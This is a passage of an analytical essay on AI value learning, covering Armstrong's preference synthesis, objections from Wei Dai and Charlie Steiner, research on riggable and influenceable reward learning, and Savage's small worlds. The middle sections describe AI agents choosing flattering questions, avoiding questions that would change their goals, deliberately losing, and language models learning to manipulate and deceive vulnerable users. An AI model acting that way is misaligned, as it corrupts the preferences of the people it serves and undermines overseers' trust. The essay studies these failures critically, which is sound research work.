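He contrasts people with a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its software. We could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then read the slot to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot, and on this view their values are whatever the idealisation produces. So we can't pick an idealisation by checking that it leaves their values intact.

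Full information seems to Carlsmith the most promising way to choose without appealing to anyone's attitudes. It corrects plain mistakes, such as when a man dotes on a puppy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. But only a mind far larger than ours could hold all the facts. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why in terms he would now understand. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. Becoming this being would make him agree with it, but brainwashing would also make him agree with the brainwasher. Learning the same facts in a different order might also have produced a being who wanted something else. And if our current knowledge doesn't settle how to weigh two things we want for their own sake, Carlsmith sees no reason why more knowledge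 would.

We could instead use the procedure the person actually wants, but she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else. It is also unclear why her wishes about procedures should outrank her other desires, or how she could discover that she had picked a bad procedure. Her idealised wishes are no better a guide, because someone could brainwash her into loving paperclips and she would then approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith also tries adding checks. Ten copies of him might think for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years of their own thinking. But he can find no reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years.

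He still thinks some choices would be mistakes whichever idealised self we consulted. For example, he expects that none of his plausible idealised selves would want him to devote his resources to eating bricks. Where the idealised selves disagree, he thinks a person has to decide which to listen to, and that in deciding she partly makes herself who she is. That may be a good way for Mrs X to think about her own life, but it is less help to the designers of an AI system, because they would be making the decision for her.

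### Is there a right answer to miss?

The circularity would be easier to avoid if moral realism were true, meaning that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. We could then define a reasonable situation as one in which people tend to judge moral questions correctly, just as we can test someone's sense of time against a clock.

Wei Dai raised this possibility in the comments under Armstrong's theory. He thought the proposal assumed that moral realism is false. Realism might be true, and the correct theory might tell us to create as much happiness as possible. In that case, Dai would count it as a terrible outcome if Armstrong's method left this theory in control of only a small fraction of the universe's resources. He was quite uncertain about such questions and preferred to avoid plans that committed him to an answer.

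Armstrong replied that he was looking for an adequate result and didn't think an optimal one existed. He would defer to anyone who had a specific account of moral truth and compelling reasons to follow it, but he thought this very unlikely, and said that moral realism seemed less coherent to him the more he worked on the problem. Strong evidence for some version of moral realism could still go into the method directly, or people could hear about the evidence and change their preferences.

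Dai also worried about relying on meta-preferences, because he thought that many people have terrible views about how to settle their own values. He would be less concerned if the method were used on someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill. But MacAskill would want to work out his values by doing philosophy, so a system that followed his wishes would apparently have to learn to do philosophy, which nobody knows how to teach it. Armstrong expected the system to produce something less satisfying but, in his view, adequate. MacAskill would see roughly why the system had built what it did, but would find parts of the result ad hoc and feel that they didn't fit together as he would like.

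Armstrong said he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences when their meta-preferences are terrible. This brings back the original charge, because somebody has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible. He particularly wanted to avoid meta-preferences that people hold confidently out of ignorance. An AI system could detect ignorance of plain facts without taking a moral view. But a person can know all the relevant facts and still want, for example, never to reconsider the morality she grew up with.

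Charlie Steiner, another writer on value learning, is even more doubtful. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he observes that people often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous to implement. He says that if he didn't already trust an AI, each additional step of this kind would make him trust it less.

Armstrong's willingness to defer also helps only if the compelling argument arrives in time. Once a powerful system has a fixed utility function, a later discovery in ethics may change nothing. Dai feared this kind of lock-in, and hoped that philosophers would first agree on how to do philosophy, much as people came to agree on how to do mathematics and science. Failing that, he wanted countries and companies to coordinate so that competition didn't force the decision early. Armstrong expected human values to become fixed soon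 anyway, as people gain the power to modify themselves, and he preferred to start from an adequate set than to let values drift until they happened to stop. A third participant pointed out that people must eventually hand control to a framework or procedure they specified in advance. If so, Dai's objection is a reason to hand over control later, and to a procedure that can still change, but people must still choose the first procedure.

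Steiner questions whether that choice has a right answer. In a comment on Armstrong's research agenda, he argued that a human being is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under some way of modelling her. Once we have fixed the model and the method of learning from it, there are no further "actual preferences" that the AI could check its answer against. The choice of model can matter a great deal. Steiner suspects that an AI using whichever concepts predict the world best would credit him with values as strange as wanting to emit carbon dioxide, since he does so with every breath. He wants the AI to try its best to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of synthesising or constructing a person's utility function rather than learning it.

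Steiner's wording puts people's wants back into the definition, so it too needs a way to decide which wants to consult first. His view also changes the circularity objection. If Mrs X has no complete set of preferences for us to find, no choice of limits can misreport them, but we can still fail her by building something she would object to.

The charge therefore matters more for some preferences than for others. Designers could compute Mrs X's preferences with a limit of five minutes of study, then an hour, then a month, and see which ones change. If she wants sushi under every limit, it doesn't matter whose idea of "reasonable" they used. But her view on eating meat might depend on whether they count a month of study as reasonable, and then their own values would help decide which view the system records as hers.

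## What stops an AI from picking the situations that suit it?

Suppose the designers count Mrs X's judgement whenever somebody asks her a short question in an ordinary week. Many questions meet those limits, so an AI system that does the asking has to choose among them. If its score depends on how well it satisfies the preferences it learns, it gains by learning preferences that are easy to satisfy.

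For example, imagine an AI that will look after people's gardens and has to find out whether each person wants a lawn (goal 1) or a wildflower meadow (goal 2). Lawns are easier, so the AI can earn 10 points if the goal is a lawn and 6 if it is a meadow. It can ask in two ways. Framing A mentions that children need somewhere to play, and a person then endorses the lawn with probability 0.9. Framing B mentions bees, and the probability drops to 0.3. The AI therefore expects:

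- 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 points from framing A
- 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 points from framing B

The AI picks A, whatever the person would have said if somebody else had asked her. It would give up as much as 2.4 points to use A, perhaps by delaying the question until her grandchildren visit. If meadows were the easier job, it would talk about bees.

Now suppose everyone answers accurately under framing B, so 30 people in every 100 want a lawn and 70 want a meadow. Under framing A, the 30 still ask for a lawn, but so do 60 of the 70 who want a meadow. An AI that treats these answers as accurate plants 90 lawns, and only 30 of them go to people who want one. If the wrong garden is worth nothing, the AI earns 3.6 points per person but calculates that it earns 9.6.

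An AI that treated the answers as evidence of what people already want would choose differently. If someone asked for a lawn under framing A, it would estimate only a one in three chance that she wanted one. Its best option under A would be to plant meadows for everybody, which is worth 4.2 points per person. It would choose framing B, which is worth 7.2, because B is more informative.

Choosing a question carefully is not wrong in itself. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how designers can influence people to state preferences that fit the model a learner uses. Choosing becomes a problem when the answer changes the AI's goal and the AI picks the question based on the goal the answer will give it.

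### Whom to ask, and whether to ask at all

A capable AI would have many ways to pick the situations that suit it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, suggests that it could choose which people to ask, or wait until they were tired or especially alert. It could also choose which moral examples to present. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to diverting the trolley and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An AI that generalises from simple examples could present whichever case generalises in its favour. In extreme cases it could bribe people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

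The AI might also avoid asking what it should value. Armstrong imagines an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It already knows that its programmer would say cakes are right, but its values change only if it hears the answer. If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay split, so it causes three deaths and scores half of 3, or 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask.

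Armstrong proposes a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each goal in future must equal the probability it gives that goal now. The careful gardener obeys this rule. Under framing B, it will end up certain that the goal is the lawn 30 per cent of the time. Under framing A, it will end up one-third sure of this 90 per cent of the time. Its average probability for the lawn is 0.3 in both cases. The cake agent breaks the rule, since asking would predictably raise its probability for cakes from 0.5 to 1.

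### Rigging and influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study AI systems that learn a reward function while acting on it. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h, meaning everything the AI did and observed. They define two properties.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the right reward function and the history serves only as evidence of those facts. Some fixed rule must give P(R | μ) for every possible environment μ, such that

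P(R | h) = the sum of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) over every environment μ.

A process is *unriggable* if, from every point in the history onwards, the AI's plan of action does not affect the average reward function it can expect to learn.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A banker's career earns 10 and a doctor's earns 1. The same learning process can have different properties, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

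| What the child believes | Can she rig the process? | Can she influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, there is a fact about what her parents think, and either parent can tell her. In the last case, she chooses her own career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, she expects an even chance of each career whichever parent she asks, so she can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where her mother would say banker and her father would say doctor, the right career depends on which parent she asks, and no fact about that world settles it beforehand.

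Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable because a Bayesian can choose which evidence to collect but cannot expect it to move her beliefs in a particular direction. The careful gardener's average came to 0.3 for the same reason.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it may reverse the rule, so that it earns the point if its side loses. The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI reverses the rule and deliberately loses.

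They also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process over a larger set of environments that leads to the same behaviour. There are usually far more possible environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing a reward function for each environment. In the child's middle case, the construction gives the world where both parents say banker the reward function 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor, and each world where they disagree an equal mix of the two careers. If the mother says banker, one world of each kind remains possible, and their average is exactly the banker's reward function. But no parent who said "banker" meant 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor, so the equivalence is little reason to trust a process just because it is unriggable.

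### Losing on every goal

Riggable processes can lead to something worse. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", and that asking her mother loses her one point whichever career she ends up with.

| | Value as a banker | Value as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking her father is better by both standards. But if she asks him she will become a doctor and score 1, and if she asks her mother she will become a banker and score 9, so she asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because the option she picks is sure to be worse under every reward function she might learn.

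They prove that an AI with an unriggable process never makes this sacrifice. Not every riggable process leads to it, but each one would under some reassignment of the reward functions. A process that looks harmless with today's goals could therefore become harmful if the designers changed the goals but kept the same way of learning.

### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy using the example of an envelope. If we tell an AI to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the contents. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can put in an easy reward function. But we could tell it to maximise what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour's time if we had never turned the AI on. It can still put in its own message, but that message is no evidence of what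 the envelope would have contained without it.

The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, such as "do nothing" or "ask the mother", and define the right reward function as whatever the original process would have learned if the AI had followed that policy. The AI's real actions can help it discover this reward function but can't change it.

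One test of this used a small grid where an AI could walk to either parent, to some money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. An AI that asked nobody stayed evenly split between the two careers.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary AI does | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual AI |
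|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (the AI knows this) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor (the AI knows this) | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary AI wastes moves asking a question it can already answer. In the second, it avoids the question for the same reason as the cake agent and assigns itself 4.9 points.

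The counterfactual AI does at least as well in every row, but the comparison favours it because the researchers scored both AIs by the counterfactual AI's default policy. If they had made "ask the father" the default, a different answer would have been correct whenever the parents disagreed. Under the remedy, the designers, rather than the AI, choose whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want an unriggable process have to get a great deal right in advance. This conflicts with Wei Dai's wish for a procedure that people can still correct. The designers may also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms that the AI can connect to the real world. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

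Armstrong's 2019 definition of preferences already works somewhat like the envelope. His map f covers every short question that could come first in Mrs X's week, so it includes her answers under both framings. If a fixed rule combines all the judgements in f, asking about children reveals one of them and doesn't change the rest. The gardener would then gain nothing by choosing the more flattering question. But this holds only if the AI estimates the whole map and doesn't just act on the answer it hears. The definition also protects only one week's preferences. If the AI works out a new map every week, it can change Mrs X this week to influence next week's map.

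### Changing the person

Armstrong gives the example of a person who thinks she would save if she were poor, but would in fact spend. This shows why it is hard to choose whether the AI should count her present judgement or her later one. If it counts her later judgement, the different routes to poverty work like framings A and B, and the AI can pick the route that leaves her easiest to satisfy. If it counts her present judgement, it can't gain this way, but it holds her later self to a judgement she disagrees with.

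Armstrong has suggested that people might agree to freeze their preferences, with some guidance from the AI. He has also suggested that if we were confident in the utility function an AI had constructed for someone, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her towards it, since people tend to reject whatever a machine tells them they want. A reader replied that the person would rebel even more if she found out. The suggestion also seems inconsistent with a proposal that discards judgements produced by manipulation.

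*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem of dates. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI takes an action, which can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another. The setting is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

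In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants the AI never to show him any, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. But if he became one, he would always want more. Suppose the AI maximises Bob's total rating, with each moment rated by Bob as he is then. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him yields a positive total by the third step.

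Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the opposite problem. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. If an AI encourages him to become one, he will hate being a poet. An AI that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though his new standards rate that life at −10 per step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

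| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as she is then | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person she ends up as | Ignores all her earlier objections, so it pays to change her |
| Initial reward | The person she was at the start | Locks in her starting views, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | Can't help her develop any better than that, and still makes Derek a poet |
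| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of her preferences unchanged | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
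| ParetoUD | Every person she could become, none of whom may do worse than with an inactive AI | Often permits only inaction |

Derek's case shows a gap in the envelope remedy. An AI that serves his initial ambition, or the ambition he would have had without the AI, can't change its own goal, so it has no reason to manipulate what it learns. But it still changes Derek, because turning him into an unhappy poet is the way to achieve that goal. Whether this wrongs him is debatable, since he wanted poetry more than happiness. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't address the question, because it prevents the AI from influencing its own goal but not from changing the person.

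A shorter planning horizon does not reliably help. It rules out slow forms of influence and makes others not worth the effort, which is why converting Bob brings a net gain only from the third step. But clickbait works at once, and a short horizon leaves out the later harm, when people stop trusting the recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Longer horizons, though, make slow influence possible and worthwhile again. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. They prove that, given enough time, real-time reward favours changing her whenever she could rate life higher on average after the change than she could before it.

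ParetoUD, their own proposal, requires "unambiguous desirability", which means that every reward function the person could come to have must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved according to one of these reward functions without getting worse according to another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, as they might welcome a good tutor's. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because his current self objects to any exposure at all. A single bizarre version of a person can therefore veto anything the AI might do, unless the designers exclude that version, which requires them to decide which possible versions are reasonable.

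They can't make that decision from the formalism alone, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, the same mathematics in Bob's example also fits a story in which the influence looks desirable. Carroll and colleagues' framework also has no direct way for a person to say which changes in herself she would welcome, which Armstrong would record as a meta-preference. They assume that the AI knows every reward function the person might have and how each could come about. They point out that this strengthens their conclusion, since the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge.

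### Influence without a motive

These examples are invented, but training can produce the behaviour they describe. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may be harder to read than simulated ones, but the result is a reason not to rely on average behaviour when checking for rigging.

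An AI can also shift what people say they value even when nobody has rewarded it for doing so. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to complete a questionnaire about their own values. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help participants think, without recommending an action or advocating any value. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced.

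The people who chatted gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had shrunk to nearly zero. Participants' impressions of the models did not predict who had shifted.

A value learner that interviewed people by chat might therefore record them as slightly more self-interested than one that gave them something to read. Averaging the results from several models would not remove the bias, because all three models moved people in much the same direction. It is also unclear which answers to prefer, since the comparison group had read AI-generated text too. The effect faded, so a practical precaution would be to leave a gap between the conversation and the questions.

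Repeated use makes people's choices harder to interpret. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted, and the researchers later ran a month-long study with OpenAI. An assistant that learned from such choices would conclude that its user prefers AI assistants. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that someone's next request may partly reflect the system's previous replies, so repeated choices are not necessarily evidence of an independent preference.

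An AI can also hold people back from adapting to new conditions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls her towards that estimate, while her experience of the world pulls her towards values that suit current conditions. In a simplified version with one value and no social influence, suppose the value that suits conditions moves from 0 to 1. At each step, experience closes a tenth of the gap between the user's value and 1, and the assistant closes three-tenths of the gap between her value and its estimate. If the assistant never updates its estimate from 0, the two pulls balance when her value reaches 0.25, and it stays there. If the assistant updates its estimate, her value eventually reaches 1.

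Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so the two sets of values can stay close while both become less suited to the times. The model assumes that assistants influence their users' values and that some values suit the times best, so it can't show how strong the effect is in real life. It does show a drawback of always relying on an old record of what someone wanted. But a quickly updated record also includes any changes the assistant has caused.

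*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates changes that an AI should follow from those it should ignore, and concludes that designers need to know what caused a change before they can choose how to handle it. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit that requires designers to know less about the cause. They would compare how a person's preferences develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and cap both the total difference and the difference at any one step. This is less rigid than forbidding all influence, and it would stop the gardener from raising support for lawns from 30 per cent to 90.

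But a good teacher might exceed the cap, and the designers would have to choose a baseline, which becomes harder once most people grow up with AI systems. The cap also leaves the incentive in place. If the gardener may move people by only five percentage points, it will raise the share who want lawns from 30 to 35 per cent, because each extra lawn is worth four more points than a meadow.

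## Must the preferences be extended to every possible world?

Suppose an AI system could estimate all of Mrs X's answers perfectly without disturbing her. It would know that she would rather not walk down a dark alley and would like a friend to come to the cinema. But she has no view on most of the futures the system could bring about. Armstrong wants the system to fill these gaps by building a single utility function from her partial preferences, a process he calls synthesis. Other theorists would leave some gaps open, or change what a preference ranks.

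### From partial preferences to one function

A utility function could match every judgement Mrs X would make and still be useless, for example by giving the same value to every world she has never thought about. To avoid this, Armstrong would have the system group similar preferences by their webs of connotations, then generalise each group. The system might group her thought about the alley with her thoughts about burglars and street fights, and use them to rank all possible worlds by how much violence and theft they contain. This ranking doesn't depend on anything else, such as how beautiful or interesting a world is.

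Armstrong thinks ordinary machine learning could do much of the grouping. A person's meta-preferences could supply some of the labels. For example, someone who wishes she were free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and the system could use that idea to separate her biases from her other preferences.

The system then puts the rankings on a common scale, weights each by how strongly she holds it, and adds them up. Suppose Mrs X has only two groups of preferences, one about safety and one about company, with weights of 3 and 2:

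| Outcome | Safety (0–10) | Company (0–10) | 3 × safety + 2 × company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends the evening at home behind guarded doors | 10 | 1 | 32 |
| Every street has a crowded party every night | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| The streets are well lit and fairly busy | 8 | 5 | 34 |

The well-lit streets win, though they rank first on neither criterion. Armstrong expects such compromises to be common, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

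Meta-preferences can adjust the weights. If Mrs X wishes she were less fearful, the system might halve the weight on safety. The totals become 17, 23 and 22, and the street parties score highest. But a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong preference. A vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour wouldn't cancel someone's love for a particular person. Armstrong also arranges preferences in levels and lets each meta-preference act only on lower levels, so that no preference can raise its own weight.

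Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. For example, a philosopher might want simple preferences to count for more. Armstrong would allow this because it changes how the system combines preferences, but he wouldn't allow a demand that the final utility function be simple, because that would dictate the result.

For preferences about the kind of person she wants to be, Armstrong suggests replacing the sum with a smooth minimum, in which the least satisfied preference largely determines the score. An ordinary minimum would give the three outcomes above scores of 1, 2 and 5, so no amount of safety could make up for having almost no company.

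Armstrong admits several of these choices are somewhat arbitrary. He compares himself to someone who starts designing a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and lets an AI finish the job. He hopes different reasonable methods would all reach an adequate result. The sum also includes very general preferences, such as "don't kill everyone", which should stop a strange combination of narrower preferences from ending in disaster. Halving one weight in the example changed the winning outcome, but that matters little if all the leading outcomes are tolerable.

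The weights could still be wrong in ways that matter. In the discussion under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a parent compares loving their children with liking chocolate. The parent is more likely at any moment to be fed up with the children than to be tired of chocolate, but wants an AI to put the children first. A system that measured the strength of a preference by its steadiness would put chocolate first. Armstrong could ask the parent which matters more, but he would then need to weigh that answer against the cravings.

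### Why Armstrong wants a utility function

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from being a utility function. He wants one because he thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of goal when a system can modify itself.

A system that maximises u would also use u to judge whether to rewrite its goal. A future version that pursued something else would usually achieve less of u, so the system keeps its goal. A system with conflicting goals might rewrite itself differently depending on which goal was guiding it at the time. Armstrong expects events to push such a system towards behaving like a utility maximiser, so he would rather choose its utility function in advance. He also thinks utility functions are easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another.

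This argument is about keeping a goal, and a mistaken utility function would be just as stable as a good one. Stability also conflicts with many people's wish to keep growing morally. Armstrong can preserve some of this growth. For example, someone may want to be an anarchist if anarchism makes people flourish most, so her politics can change as she learns more while her underlying preference stays fixed. He also considers making people's values gradually less selfish, but that feels like a cheat to him because everyone would know in advance where their values would end up. Values that really change are less efficient, so people would have to care enough about change to accept the loss.

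Another argument in the same discussion of utility functions is that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so we lose little by replacing them with a consistent approximation. This argument works better for contradictory preferences than for missing ones. If Mrs X wants two incompatible things, any system has to disappoint her somewhere. But if she has no view about which of two outcomes is better, a system that ranks them is acting on a preference she doesn't have, not compromising between her wishes.

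### What it would take to extend a preference

Armstrong works through a simplified synthesis in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where a robot handles two kinds of object, called rubes and bleggs, in a room with a conveyor belt. One of its preferences is that moving anything on the belt a step to the right is bad. Another is a function that compares any two spots on the floor. Extending a preference across such a room is easy because whoever invents the room decides what is in it.

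As Wei Dai objected, it is much harder to extend a preference for positive conscious experiences, which nobody can recognise in every physical system. Even a simple preference for company can raise this problem. Suppose an AI could give each person a perfectly safe room and artificial companions who seem exactly like friends. This outcome scores 10 for safety. If the companions count as company, it might score 10 for that too, and its total of 50 would beat the 34 for well-lit streets. If they don't count, its total is 30 and it loses. The system can't find out whether they count by studying more of Mrs X's evenings, because all the friends she has ever had were conscious.

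Armstrong replied that this problem belongs to an earlier stage, in which the system works out what the symbols in a person's mental model refer to. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. Assigning the problem to an earlier stage doesn't make it easier, though, because we can check whether a mental symbol predicts the presence of a rabbit by looking for one, but nobody knows how to look for enjoyment in an unfamiliar machine. Dai suggested that people extend concepts like enjoyment to unfamiliar cases by doing philosophy, and that we might be able to teach an AI to do the same if we better understood how we do it.

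In the same reply, Armstrong said he was unsure whether partial preferences needed to cover every world before the system combined them. If they don't, the system might leave a preference undefined in any world where that preference's central concept fails.

Armstrong doesn't expect anyone to compute the full utility function exactly, since it depends on millions of judgements that nobody will observe. He argues that even a poor approximation would avoid terrible outcomes. For example, an AI might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. We can see that most people would reject this, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. Dai pointed out that this argument fails if a separate algorithm produces the utility function and hands it to the AI, because the AI's intelligence then plays no part in getting the function right. Armstrong replied that the AI would receive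 the definition of the ideal function, along with valid ways to approximate it. Dai then asked how we could be confident that the definition captured what we care about. Armstrong referred him to the safeguards in the proposal, but said this needed more research.

Another reader asked what the utility function takes as input. In the proposal, Armstrong has it take states of the world and of the person, including their history, since people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead. The reader wanted to know more specifically how the system describes the world, and whether that description includes the AI's own internal state. An AI can improve its picture of the world as it learns, but Armstrong fixes the utility function at the start. If the function takes arrangements of solid objects as input, and the AI comes to describe everything in terms of quantum fields, someone has to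 translate between the two descriptions. A different reader noted that even if we knew what a person's concepts refer to in the world, we would still have to find the same things in the AI's model.

Armstrong lists such questions among the problems that his proposal doesn't cover. The reader doubted that they could be kept separate from it, and that doubt seems justified, because we can't say what "every possible world" means until we know how to describe a world. Some preferences may not be about worlds at all. For instance, we might want an AI to accept correction, which concerns how it makes decisions. One commenter observed that we could only put this into a utility function by converting a score for ways of deciding into a score for the worlds they lead to, and each conversion could introduce errors.

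Even if a system solved all these problems, the person might reject its answer. Armstrong expects that when an AI tells someone "this is what you really prefer", she will almost inevitably say no. The system can't easily include this reaction in its synthesis, because a preference for rejecting the result of any synthesis refers to the process weighing it. Armstrong doesn't solve the problem of self-referential preferences like this.

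He suspects that people would object mainly to having the result imposed on them, much as a chess player might want to win by a clever combination and not because her opponent fell ill. He therefore suggests that the AI could show the person a first version and refine it with her. This seems more promising than his other idea of subtly manipulating her to accept it. He also thinks her other preferences should stop the AI from forcibly rewriting her to fit the result.

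Steiner thought it would be bad public relations to have to begin every explanation by telling people that they have no actual preferences. Armstrong proposed saying that they have no consistent preferences, so the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties. But Mrs X may have a better reason than pride to refuse. If several ways of filling a gap in her preferences fitted her equally well, and the system chose one, she is right to deny that the result is what she really prefers.

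### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave one of the standard arguments for maximising expected utility in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Taken literally, his theory requires a person to choose a single plan for her whole life after considering everything that might happen. Savage thought that people couldn't even plan a picnic this way. In practice, he said, they decide within "small worlds", descriptions of the situation that leave out most distinctions.

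In his best-known example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to check, or throw it away. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the egg is good. A six-egg omelette is worth 10 to her, a five-egg omelette 8 and no omelette 0, and having to wash the saucer lowers the value by 1.

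| Action | Egg is good (0.9) | Egg is rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Break it into a saucer first | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Throw it away | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

She should use the bowl, but the value of 0 for having no omelette assumes that she is eating alone. Suppose there is an even chance that a hungry guest will arrive, that having nothing to serve would then be worth −10 to her, and that the other values stay the same. Having no omelette is now worth −5 on average, so breaking the egg into the bowl is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, and she should use the saucer.

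The calculation changes if we include the shop downstairs. There is also an even chance that the shop is open. If it is, she can replace ruined eggs and eat late, with or without the guest, which is worth 6. Losing the omelette is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 on average. Using the bowl is now worth 9.05, so she should go back to it.

A small world gives the right answer if each of its values is already a correct average over the details it leaves out. If she had known at the start that losing the omelette was worth 0.5 on average, adding the guest and the shop would have changed nothing. But she needs to know about the larger world to check such an average. Savage acknowledged that he could not state criteria for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience.

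For an everyday decision such as choosing Mrs X's supper, an AI can ignore most of the universe, and her past suppers show which details usually matter. It could add details only when they might change its choice. But with a redesigned city, neither she nor the AI has the experience to tell which omitted details matter, so it is hard to know when the small world is detailed enough.

### Ranking only where every candidate agrees

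An AI could describe both outcomes fully and decline to rank them, instead of leaving out details. In 1962, the game theorist Robert Aumann worked out a theory of utility for people with incomplete preferences. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the standard axioms. In his theory, a single utility function can still give A a higher number than B whenever a person prefers A to B. But A may also get the higher number when she has no preference between them.

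To represent the gaps as well, we can use a set U of utility functions. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the other usual conditions, there is a set U such that

A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u(A) is at least that of u(B), for every u in U.

If the functions in U disagree about A and B, the pair stays unranked.

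The jam shopper's purchases left three candidate utility functions. Here they are again, applied to her usual natural jam, the very healthy synthetic jam, and a jam that is natural and traditional but unhealthy:

| Utility function | Usual natural jam | Healthy synthetic jam | Unhealthy traditional jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × natural | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| natural + healthy + traditional | 3 | 1 | 2 |
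| 3 × healthy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of all three | 9 | 4 | 5 |

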